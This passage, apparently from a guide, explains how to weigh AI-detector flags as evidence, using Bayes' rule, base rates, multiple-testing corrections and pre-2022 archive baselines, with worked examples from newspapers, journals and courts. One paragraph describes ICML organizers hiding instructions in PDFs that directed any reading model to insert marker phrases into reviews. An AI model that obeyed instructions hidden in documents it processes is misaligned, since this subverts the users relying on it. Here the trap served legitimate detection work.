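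The order doesn't set an accuracy standard for detectors or mention Pangram or GPTZero. But an accuser can easily make a similar mistake with a good detector by trusting it on a kind of writing it hasn't been tested on. The leading detectors now rarely flag wholly human English prose as AI-written if it runs to a few hundred words or more and is the sort of writing the tests covered. An accused institution that answers a flag by saying these tools flag everything is relying on evidence from 2023. The detectors' low error rates don't carry over to short extracts, translated text, or prose that a model has polished, and a detector can miss most of a humanizer's output.

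These tests also don't report a separate rate for institutional documents such as court rulings, ministry letters or university policies. Their human texts were essays, news stories, novels, reviews, abstracts and web pages. Committees write many institutional documents from templates, using long-standing stock phrases. One might expect human and AI text to overlap most in such formulaic writing, though Schnell points out that only testing can show whether they do. Anyone who has an institution's archive from before November 2022 can easily run that test by putting the old documents through a detector and counting the flags.

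## What a detector flag proves about one document

The chance that AI wrote a flagged document depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI writing is among similar documents. Suppose a detector catches 97 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, and it flags a ministry's report. If AI writes one in ten such reports, the chance that it wrote this one is about 92 percent. If it writes one in a thousand, the chance is about 9 percent. A critic therefore can't infer a 99 percent chance from the 1 percent false-positive rate alone.

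### Bayes' rule

Let A be the event that AI wrote the document, H the event that a person did, and F the flag. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation once the flag is known:

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / P(F)

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(F), which is hard to know, and leaves

P(A | F) / P(H | F) = [P(F | A) / P(F | H)] × [P(A) / P(H)],

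or, in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Odds are another way to write a probability, so 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99 and 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before the scan, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate.

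Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia consider a conference that receives 20,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant papers. A flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 80.

| | 5% of authors break the rule | 1% of authors break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 160 |
| Compliant papers | 19,000 | 19,800 |
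| False flags | 190 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 45% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the counting. At a 5 percent violation rate, the posterior odds are 80 × 1/19, or about 4.2 to 1. At 1 percent, they are 80 × 1/99, or about 0.8 to 1, so most accused authors did nothing wrong. If the conference loosened the threshold until the detector flagged 5 percent of compliant papers, it would accuse 990 innocent authors and 160 guilty ones. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that AUROC, a common benchmark score for how well a detector ranks AI text above human text, would be the same in all three situations.

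### The prosecutor's fallacy

The ministry's critic committed the prosecutor's fallacy by confusing the probability that human writing is flagged with the probability that flagged writing is human. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, imagines a thief with red hair and brown eyes in a city of two million people, 200 of whom fit that description. An innocent resident has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of fitting it. But if the police charge a man only because he fits, the chance that he is the thief is 1 in 200, since all 200 people are equally likely to be the thief.

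Cuellar's real example is the British trial of Sally Clark, whom prosecutors accused of murdering her two infant sons. The pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the probability of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He got that number by squaring the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500, which assumes the deaths were independent, though siblings share genes and a home. Even with a correct figure, the jury would have needed to compare it with the probability that a mother murders two babies, which is also tiny. The jury convicted Clark in 1999. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that a pathologist had withheld test results.

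Listeners can still commit the fallacy when an expert reports a likelihood ratio. If the expert says the ratio is 100 and a listener hears "100 to 1 that he did it", the listener has assumed prior odds of 1 to 1, meaning the accused was as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone produced evidence.

A detector's percentage can also depend on an assumption about how common AI text is. Schnell notes that a score calibrated on a collection that is half human and half AI may not be accurate where AI text is rarer. Suppose that in the evenly split collection, 98 percent of documents scored "98 percent" are AI-written. Those are odds of 49 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 49. Where AI wrote only 1 percent of documents, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same score implies odds of 49 to 99, or about 33 percent.

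### One flagged report

Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts in their test and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones, which puts its false positive rate below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then at least 0.97 / 0.00031, or about 3,100. On the verbal scale that European forensic laboratories use for these ratios, which Cuellar describes, that would count as "strong" support.

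With a prior of 1 percent, the posterior odds are 3,100 to 99, or a probability of about 97 percent. With a prior of 0.1 percent, they are 3,100 to 999, or about 76 percent. An accuser could fairly call 97 percent convincing.

The strength of a flag as evidence depends heavily on whether the flagged report resembles the texts used to test the detector. If the true false positive rate for that kind of writing is 1 percent, the likelihood ratio drops to 97, and a 1 percent prior probability of AI authorship rises to only about 49 percent. The table gives the probability that AI wrote a flagged document, assuming a 97 percent detection rate.

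| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3,100 | 76% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 970 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 194 | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| 1% | 97 | 9% | 49% | 92% |
| 5% | 19 | 2% | 16% | 68% |

The lower rows are realistic. Gemini 4 Carbon, which wrongly flagged only one of the 9,687 documents, flagged 0.5 percent of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Desai and colleagues caution that some of these may be AI-written. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which presents a different kind of detector, reports that a threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts in English flagged 11.82 percent of human texts in Spanish. If the detection rate stayed the same, this increase would cut the likelihood ratio by more than half.

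An accuser who is unsure which row applies should average the false positive rates, not the final probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the 0.03 percent rate holds for ministry reports and a 10 percent chance that the true rate is 1 percent. The average is about 0.13 percent, and with that rate a flag raises a 1 percent prior to about 88 percent. Most of the average comes from the unlikely 1 percent rate, so even modest doubt about whether the detector's test results apply to ministry reports can matter more than how low the tested rate was.

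Scanning the institution's documents from before ChatGPT can show which row applies. If the detector flags none of *n* old reports, the likelihood ratio is at least about *n*/3. So 300 unflagged old reports support a ratio of about 100, and about 3,000 support a ratio of 1,000.

### Where the prior comes from

A prior usually starts from the base rate, which is how common the suspected conduct is in the accused's group. It can be very high. Isley and colleagues found that 56 percent of the 2025 applicants to one master's program had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written with high confidence, though the program required them to attest that they had not used generative AI. In a group like that, a document flagged by a good detector is very likely to be AI-written.

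The base rate has to match the conduct alleged. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on protecting coursework from AI cheating, calculates the probability that a flagged student blindly copied an AI assistant's answers, using priors of 1 and 5 percent. It warns that these priors were not converted from survey estimates of AI use or misconduct in general, which cover much more than blind copying. The same caution applies to the survey in which 65 percent of chief academic officers said they use AI to draft communications. That figure includes officers who use AI only for an occasional letter, so the share of letters that AI drafted could be far smaller.

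Other evidence can raise the prior above the base rate, but a reader's suspicion doesn't raise it much. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers rate essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, 67.8 percent were in that half. The likelihood ratio of an officer's suspicion is therefore about 68/32, or 2.1, which raises a 1 percent prior to about 2 percent. This ratio combines weak and strong suspicions, and a confident judgment may deserve more weight.

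The base rate is often unknown. Cuellar discusses a murder case that depended on a zipper pull tab, in which nobody knew how many other tabs were in circulation, and recommends repeating the calculation with several guesses to show how much they affect the answer. In that case, the posterior odds were very small under every guess. An accusation is well supported if the evidence is convincing at priors of both 0.1 and 10 percent. If it is convincing only at a 10 percent prior, the accuser should justify that prior.

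### Drafted or merely edited

All of these figures compare AI-written text with text that a person wrote unaided. Where a rule permits AI editing but forbids AI drafting, an accuser must distinguish two kinds of AI text, and a flag is weak evidence of which kind a document is. In the 2023–25 sample from Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged about 97 percent of the abstracts that a model wrote from the article and 80 percent of those that a model only reworded. The likelihood ratio for drafting against editing is 97/80, or about 1.2. If an accuser thought the two equally likely before the scan, a flag raises the probability of drafting to about 55 percent. GPTZero's ratio is about 1.8 because it flagged fewer of the reworded abstracts. Lighter edits than these might be easier to tell from drafting.

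A journal that permits AI editing might receive 1,000 papers, of which 670 were written without AI, 300 were written by authors who had a model polish the prose, and 30 were drafted by a model. At Pangram's rates, the journal would flag about 240 of the polished papers, 29 of the drafted ones and almost none of the rest. Nearly all the flagged papers would involve AI use, but only about 11 percent would break the journal's rules. The detector's false positive rate would be close to zero for AI use but about 25 percent for rule-breaking.

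Disguising AI text can make a flag evidence of honesty, since the detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent of Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts. If everyone who broke the rule used a humanizer and no one who only polished did, then at those rates an honest author would be about 20 times more likely to be flagged than one who broke the rule.

### How sure is sure enough

Bayes' rule gives a probability but doesn't say when it is high enough to act on. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C1 be the cost of finding against an innocent party, C2 the cost of letting a guilty one go, and p the probability of guilt. Finding against the accused has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and declining to do so has an expected cost of p × C2. The first is smaller when

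p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the balance of probabilities. If a false finding is ten times worse, it is 10/11, or about 91 percent, close to the figure that commentators suggest for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A ratio of three to one gives the 75 percent they suggest for clear and convincing evidence. The likelihood ratio needed to reach a threshold is C1/C2 times the prior odds against guilt:

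| Cost of a false finding against a missed one | Threshold | Ratio needed, prior 0.1% | Prior 1% | Prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 999 | 99 | 9 |
| Three to one | 75% | 2,997 | 297 | 27 |
| Ten to one | 91% | 9,990 | 990 | 90 |

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 3,100 meets every threshold of proof at a 1 percent prior, but falls well short of the strictest at a 0.1 percent prior. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 97 just misses the balance of probabilities at a 1 percent prior.

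The harm from a wrong decision depends on the institution and on the step in the case. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest that a university may care most about false accusations and a journal about fabricated citations that survive into the literature. Within a single case, a request for drafts takes an innocent author about an hour. If missing a violation is 20 times worse than that, asking is justified once the probability of a violation exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. A flag that leaves the probability at 49 percent is therefore a good reason to ask questions but a poor basis for punishment.

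Courts resist numbers like these, with good reason. Cuellar argues that an expert who states the probability of guilt has to assume a prior and weigh evidence outside the expert's field, which is the job of the judge or jury. The expert should report only the likelihood ratio. But lay people find likelihood ratios hard to understand, and in *R v Adams* (1996) the English Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors to apply Bayes' theorem.

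A deeper objection is to using base rates as evidence against an individual. More than half of the 2025 applicants in Isley and colleagues' study apparently broke the rule. On the balance of probabilities, an office could find against every one of them without reading an essay, which no fair tribunal would do. If the office used the shares of international and domestic applicants whom GPTZero flagged, 69 and 39 percent, as priors, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability of guilt to 96 percent for an international applicant and 86 percent for a domestic one. At a 91 percent threshold, the office would punish the first and clear the second on identical evidence. Courts generally want evidence of what the person did, which a group's record doesn't provide.

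A panel that treats a flag as sufficient proof has assumed a high enough prior, even if it never states one. It can check that assumption without choosing a prior by working out how high the prior would have to be. If a false accusation is treated as ten times as bad as a missed case, the break-even prior is about 9 percent for a likelihood ratio of 97 and about 0.3 percent for a likelihood ratio of 3,100. A panel can usually argue sensibly about whether the accusation was at least 9 percent likely to be true before the scan.

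### Searching until something turns up

Institutions publish many documents, and a critic can run all of them through a detector. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the probability that the detector flags none of 300 human-written documents is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So even if the institution has never used AI, the critic has about a 95 percent chance of at least one flag and should expect about three. At a 0.03 percent rate, it takes about 10,000 documents to reach the same 95 percent chance, and a large ministry's website may well have that many.

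The search doesn't change the likelihood ratio for the flagged document, which is still 97. But a critic who found the document by searching the archive has no separate reason to suspect it, so the prior is only the archive's base rate. Finding at least one flag gives almost no support to the broader claim that the institution has used AI somewhere. The probability of at least one flag is 95 percent if that claim is false and at most 100 percent if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.05.

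The number of documents that weren't flagged matters too. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written documents, a scan of 300 documents should produce at most three false flags on average. One flag is fewer than would be expected even if people wrote all 300. Forty flags would be serious, because false ones would make up at most about 7.5 percent of them. In general, the expected share of flags that are false is at most the false positive rate divided by the share of documents flagged. An accuser who publishes only the hits withholds the total number scanned, which readers need for this calculation.

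Scanning a document in sections also raises the chance that it is wrongly flagged. If a critic scans 20 sections of a report separately, with a 1 percent false positive rate and independent errors, a report written entirely by humans has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag. Isley and colleagues, who had several essays from each applicant, accounted for this by choosing detector settings based on the share of applicants wrongly flagged. Only high-confidence "AI" verdicts from GPTZero and "AI" verdicts from Pangram kept that share below 1 percent on average.

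A simple correction is to divide the acceptable overall risk by the number of scans. Someone who accepts a 5 percent risk of at least one false flag across 300 documents needs a false positive rate of about 0.017 percent per document. Pangram's own figure of 0.0041 percent would be low enough, but Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human-written documents are too few to confirm it.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and other organizers of the machine learning conference ICML describe how they looked for language model use among some reviewers who had agreed to avoid it. They hid instructions in every submitted PDF telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The method flagged 795 reviews, and a person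 checked each one, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just mentioning the hidden text.

In an update, Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review from these reviewers at 0.0001. This is called the family-wise error rate because it covers the whole set of tests. The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of the total, which implies roughly 80,000 reviews. A detector with a 0.03 percent false positive rate could wrongly flag about 25 of them. The trap's weakness was that reviewers who knew about it could easily avoid it, and the organizers say it may have caught only the most careless offenders.

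### Two detectors are not two witnesses

An accuser who gets flags from two detectors can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, so that a human text that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the second. If they do, and each has a 97 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false positive rate, the product is about 9,400, which raises a 1 percent prior to 99 percent. Roy Meadow assumed the same kind of independence at Sally Clark's murder trial, when he squared the probability of one cot death to get the probability of two in the same family.

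Detectors make some of the same mistakes. In the 2023 study of TOEFL essays, if the errors of the seven detectors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most about three of the 91 essays (0.613⁷ × 91). All seven flagged 18. Those detectors are out of date, but the likely cause is that some human writing has features many detectors associate with AI, which could affect newer detectors too. Karr and colleagues found a correlation above 0.7 between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores, but their sample mixed human and AI text, so the correlation partly reflects both detectors being right about the same documents.

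If the second detector wrongly flags half of the human texts that the first one wrongly flags, both detectors flag the same 0.5 percent of human texts, not the 0.01 percent expected if their errors were independent. The combined likelihood ratio is then about 190, which raises a 1 percent prior to about 66 percent. A single flag raises it to 49 percent, and two flags with independent errors would raise it to about 99 percent.

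Under the same assumptions, if the first detector flags a document and the second clears it, the combined ratio is only about 6 and the probability is between 5 and 6 percent. An accuser who reports the flag but omits the clean result makes the probability look like about 50 percent.

Asking a chatbot for a second opinion has the same problem. Desai and colleagues found that when different models explained their verdicts on the same text, they largely cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way. Agreement among several models may therefore be little more than one observation about style, repeated. Multiplying likelihood ratios is closer to valid when the second piece of evidence has nothing to do with style, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a log showing what the author asked a model to do.

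## Measuring AI use across an institution's documents

A critic who can't prove that AI wrote any one of a ministry's reports may still be able to prove that the ministry writes with AI. Evidence too weak to settle a single case can become overwhelming when it recurs across thousands of documents. For example, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, report that the word *these* appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33 percent. They estimate that 68 percent of that month's abstracts were written with AI assistance, which implies that about 58 percent of the AI-assisted ones contained the word. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 58/33, or 1.8, so finding *these* in one abstract barely changes the probability that its authors used AI. But about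 330 of every 1,000 human-written abstracts should contain the word, give or take 30, so chance can't explain a count of 500.

### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare a year's deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They projected the 2021–2022 trend forward to 2024 and compared the expected share with the actual one. *Delves* appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing *potential*, a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests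 that at least 5.2 percent of that year's abstracts had gone through a language model.

Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set of words AI favors, to catch those that a single word would miss. The share of 2024 abstracts containing such a word exceeded the expected share by 13.6 points for a set of 291 rarer words, and by 13.4 points for a set of ten common words, including *crucial* and *insights*. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts.

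Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so the researchers ran the same count on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its trend by more than one point. The pandemic produced many excess words, but nearly all named its subject matter, such as *lockdown* and *remdesivir*. In 2024, nearly all the excess words were stylistic, which a new research topic wouldn't explain.

The 13.5 percent is a minimum. It leaves out AI-assisted abstracts that contain none of the chosen words, and those that would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues correct for the overlap with ordinary human usage. If β is the share of documents written with AI help, the share that contains a marker word is

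q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_AI,

which rearranges to

β = (q − p_human) / (p_AI − p_human).

Nobody can observe p_AI, the share of AI-assisted documents that contain the word, but it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives the smallest β, or share of AI-assisted documents, that fits the data. For *these*, that is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25 percent, compared with a raw gap of 17 percentage points. Holzwarth and colleagues then search for the set of words that gives the highest minimum. Since nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one word from that set, they treat the result as an estimate of β rather than just a minimum. They estimate that 89 percent of the open-access biomedical papers in their sample from December 2025 had AI-assisted writing somewhere in the main text.

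Holzwarth and colleagues put AI use in 2025 at 68 percent, but that estimate depends heavily on the trend line for human word use. For one fixed set of words, the share of papers containing at least one rose from 83 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2025. If human writers had picked up enough AI vocabulary on their own to bring the expected share for 2025 to 90 percent, the formula would give 50 percent. The researchers think such borrowing is small and slow, and they point out that surveys of scientists give figures similar to their estimate. Their method came within two points of the right answer in a simulation, but they gave it the correct human frequencies, so the simulation didn't test the trend line.

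A ministry also publishes far fewer documents than PubMed indexes. With 300 reports from before ChatGPT and 300 from after it, a word that normally appears in a third of reports would have to appear in about 41% of the later ones before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Estimating the mixture of human and AI text

Excess words can be counted without any sample of AI text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, use such a sample, which lets them estimate the share of text that came from a model. For each kind of document, they estimate P_H(x) and P_A(x), the chances that a human or a model produces the text x. The first comes from writing that predates ChatGPT and the second from AI versions of human documents. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025)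 describes how the researchers made these: a model compressed a human text and then expanded the result into a new document. If a share α of the collection comes from AI, the probability of seeing x is

(1 − α) × P_H(x) + α × P_A(x).

The researchers choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable. They check the method on documents from 2022 that predate ChatGPT, where α should be zero, and get about 1.5 percent for complaints to a US consumer finance regulator and 2 to 3 percent for corporate press releases. By late 2024 the estimates were about 18 percent for the complaints and up to 24 percent for the press releases. For press releases from United Nations country teams, the estimate rose from 3.1 percent in early 2023 to 13.7 percent in the third quarter of 2024.

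The UN result is the most useful here because the UN issued those press releases in its own name. But the 13.7 percent is a share of the text, so it could mean that a model wrote one release in seven from start to finish, or that staff used a model for about a paragraph of every release.

The method's weakness is that P_A depends on which models the researchers use and how they prompt them. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies that applied this kind of model to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated AI use at 18 percent and 35 percent.

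### Running a detector over an archive

A detector's flag can do the same job as a marker word. If s is the true share of AI-written documents, the flagged share is s times the detection rate, plus (1 − s) times the false positive rate. Solving for s gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

This is Holzwarth and colleagues' equation, but it uses a flag instead of a word. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

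Suppose a newspaper scans 2,000 ministry reports from 2025 and 2026, and the detector flags 260 of them, or 13 percent. The detector also flags 10 of the ministry's 1,000 reports from before November 2022, or 1 percent. If it catches 85 percent of AI-written reports, the true share is

(0.13 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14 percent,

or about 286 reports, with a margin of about two points either way for sampling error. About 17 of the 260 flags are probably false, and the detector has probably missed about 43 AI-written reports. The newspaper can't tell which ones. It can still be sure that something changed at the ministry, because at the old rate it would have expected about 20 flags.

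The detection rate affects the size of the estimate but not the conclusion that there was some AI use. For the same flags, the formula gives:

| Detection rate | Estimated share written by AI |
|---|---|
| 97% | 12.5% |
| 85% | 14% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 32% | 39% |

*SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in mathematical writing, reports that Pangram 4 caught only 32 percent of AI-written proofs when given text extracted from PDFs. Scanning can also make human writing look AI-generated, because software that reads text from page images can insert symbols that AI models favor. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, but an accuser who compares scanned paper reports from 2015 with web pages from 2026 may be measuring differences in file format rather than in AI use. If the scanned text inflates the baseline, the accuser will underestimate AI use.

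### Newspapers, economics papers and lawsuits

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles from the online editions of 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025. They ran the articles through Pangram, an AI detector whose founders, Emi and Spero, co-wrote the paper. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles AI-generated and 4 percent mixed, for a total of 9.1 percent after rounding. The rate was 1.7 percent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones.

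The study's baseline was opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1 percent, so correcting for false positives hardly changes the 9.1 percent figure. But opinion pieces in national papers are an odd control for local news, which includes many formulaic weather and sports reports. Weather had the highest AI scores of any topic. Automation probably explains much of that, since one newspaper owner discloses that it uses AI for weather reports. Still, weather reports from 2021 would have been a better comparison.

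Russell and colleagues also checked Pangram against GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and half human. The detectors agreed on 88.2 percent. Nearly all the disagreement was over the AI half, where GPTZero labelled 108 of the 500 articles human. The researchers suggest that the two programs treat mixed text differently, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they left out the articles Pangram had labelled mixed and counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. If GPTZero was right about all 108, the share of fully AI-generated articles in the survey would fall from 5.2 to about 4.1 percent. AI use would still be widespread, but more than a fifth of Pangram's AI labels would be false accusations.

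The team then looked for disclosure in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. The author had not disclosed any AI use in 96.5 percent of them, and the publisher had not in 94 percent. However, 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and 2 prohibited it. At most of these newspapers, an outsider could not point to any rule requiring disclosure.

In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran a similar analysis on his own field. He used Pangram, which supplied $5,000 in credits at his request, to classify 300-word windows of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and economics papers from the arXiv preprint server. Pangram flagged almost none of the 2022 papers. By 2026, it flagged at least one window in nearly half of the arXiv papers and roughly a quarter of the NBER papers,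 with most of the growth since 2025.

Counting every paper with at least one flagged window can inflate the count, since a long paper gives the detector many chances to err. False positives can't account for the rise, since the detector flagged almost nothing in 2022. But the measure doesn't distinguish an author who had a model polish one paragraph from one who had it write the whole paper.

Without a good baseline, estimates of AI use in court filings can be far off. Researchers at Stanford University collected complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four state courts. Stanford HAI's November 2026 account of the work, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats standard phrases, so it gives a detector less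 evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

To choose among the settings, the researchers needed filings of known origin. For AI text, they used filings from a public database of cases in which judges had admonished people for citing court decisions that don't exist. They combined these with human-written controls in a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Their calibration method, ScoreMix, then estimates how many new filings look more like those with invented citations than like those from before ChatGPT. By that measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. People who file invented citations are probably careless users of AI, so the method may miss filings by careful users. That would make the estimate too low, and the researchers describe it as conservative.

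KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) adds that the figure excludes debt collection cases and that San Francisco's was also above a third. Studies of federal courts also found signs of AI use. *The New Pro Se* (2026) scored complaints on sentence length, vocabulary and words typical of AI, set its threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT, and found a net increase of 9.8 percent in flagged complaints. Without examining the wording of complaints, *Pro Se Automation* found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases brought by people without lawyers, long steady at about 11 percent, had risen to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. That rise is consistent with chatbots helping people to sue, though other causes could contribute. These findings concern the people who file lawsuits. Testing whether judges use AI would require scanning their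 opinions and comparing them with older ones from the same court.

### An institution's own archive as the baseline

An institution's documents from before ChatGPT are the best control for its house style. They have the same stock phrases, templates and subject matter as its newer documents, and often the same authors, so if formulaic official prose triggers a detector, the old documents should trigger it too.

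Russell and colleagues collected all 20,132 articles that ten reporters had published online. Each reporter had at least three flagged articles in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before November 2022, but it flagged 15.7 percent of those from 2023, 36.1 percent from 2024 and 40.4 percent from 2025. Because the researchers chose these reporters for their flagged articles, the 40 percent figure doesn't describe reporters in general. But the older articles rule out the defense that these ten reporters naturally write like a chatbot.

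To run the same test on a ministry, an accuser should:

1. Choose a type of document, such as annual reports, and a range of years before scanning anything.
2. Find copies with reliable dates. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who appeared to have republished old stories in AI-assisted versions, and retrieved the originals from the Internet Archive.
3. Convert every file to text in the same way, and remove headers and captions from all of them.
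4. Scan everything with one version of one detector, and decide beforehand whether "mixed" counts as a flag.
5. Report the flagged share for each year, including the years with no flags.

A rise in AI-like wording that begins in 2023 or later suggests AI use, while one that begins in 2019 suggests a new template or communications team. Even the later rise could have an innocent cause, such as a new style guide or newly hired contractors that year, so the institution should have a chance to explain it.

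### The Pan African Review test

In 2026, the online magazine *Pan African Review* became an unplanned test of the archive method. Its article *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* argues that schools in former British colonies teach a formal, carefully structured English that detectors and editors may mistake for AI writing. Whitcomb's *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram rated the article 100 percent AI-generated.

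Pangram flagged none of the 150 pre-2024 articles from the magazine that the blogger Cremieux tested, though it should have flagged some if the magazine's formal English caused the flag. The flagged share rose slightly in 2024 and steeply in 2025 and 2026. With no flags among the 150 older articles, the false positive rate for the magazine could still be as high as 2 percent, but that is far too low to explain the later figures.

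A skeptic can reply that Pangram may have been trained on the magazine's archive, labeled "human". It would then classify the old articles as human whatever their style, and the baseline would be worthless. Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, raises a similar concern about Pangram's claim of zero false positives on 25,996 student essays. She notes that in language technology, perfect scores usually mean something is wrong with the test, such as test data leaking into the training data. Her larger complaint is that people use detectors to hold Black authors to impossible standards of proof.

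Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told Cremieux that Pangram had not trained on the magazine's articles. Spero has an interest in saying so, but the timing of the flags supports him. Training on the archive would produce a sudden jump in flags at the date where the training data ended. The flags instead rose over three years, which looks more like writers or editors taking up AI. A separate count for 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the rise, would strengthen the case.

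Private documents can be used to test a detector on text its maker has never seen. Whitcomb ran Pangram on two science fiction novels of about 35,000 words each, which he had written years before ChatGPT and never released, and on about 10,000 words of more recent unpublished posts. Pangram flagged none of it. This result covers only one writer's style, but an institution may have thousands of internal memos, letters and drafts from before 2022. If it blames its house style for a flag, it could scan a random sample of them and publish the count, provided it can do so without sending confidential material to an outside company. If it can run this test and won't, the house-style defense deserves less weight.

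### What the estimates leave open

None of these methods can establish that a particular document is AI-written. Kobak and colleagues say that their analysis can't pick out individual abstracts, and Russell and colleagues decline to assert who or what wrote any article. The institution-wide estimate can supply the base rate for a case against one document. In the ministry example, 243 flags are correct and 17 are false, so a flagged report has about a 93 percent chance of being AI-written, but any given report could still be one of the 17.

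Institution-wide estimates don't identify who used AI, and an average can hide how unevenly people use it. Of the 34,608 writers in the newspaper study, only 1,453 had any flagged content. Some AI text may also come from outside the institution. Russell and colleagues describe an article that Pangram rated human-written but that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which a source had probably sent to the reporter.

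Estimates based on word frequency cannot separate drafting from editing, because a word like *crucial* can enter a text whether a model wrote the text or only corrected its English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 37 percent for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent for the rest. Many authors in the second group may be using AI to translate or polish, which many journals allow. Kobak and colleagues suggest that such gaps may also arise because native speakers are better at noticing and removing words that a model overuses.

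If a ministry allows AI editing, an estimated AI share of 14 percent is consistent with everyone following the rules. If it bans AI from its reports or has told the public that it never uses AI, the estimate is direct evidence against the ministry, because even one AI-written report breaks the ban or makes the statement false. The accuser would then have proved that somebody at the ministry, or working for it, used AI, but would still need drafts, logs or an admission to find out who.

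## False references, leftover chatbot text and records of how a document was made

False references prompted the accusations against Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government, the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report and a KPMG report on AI. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on writing style, so it avoids the problem that human and AI prose can look alike. The best of it, such as a log of what someone typed into a chatbot, can settle whether a person used AI. A false reference is much weaker evidence of AI use, but it is excellent evidence that nobody checked the document.

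### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by how strongly each usually points to AI use.

| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent explanation | How people lose or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Who used which tool, and for what task | The admission concerns a different, permitted use | They leave out the awkward part |
| Prompts and chatbot logs | What went into the model and what came out | The author asked but didn't use the answer | They delete chats, use private accounts or fake a screenshot |
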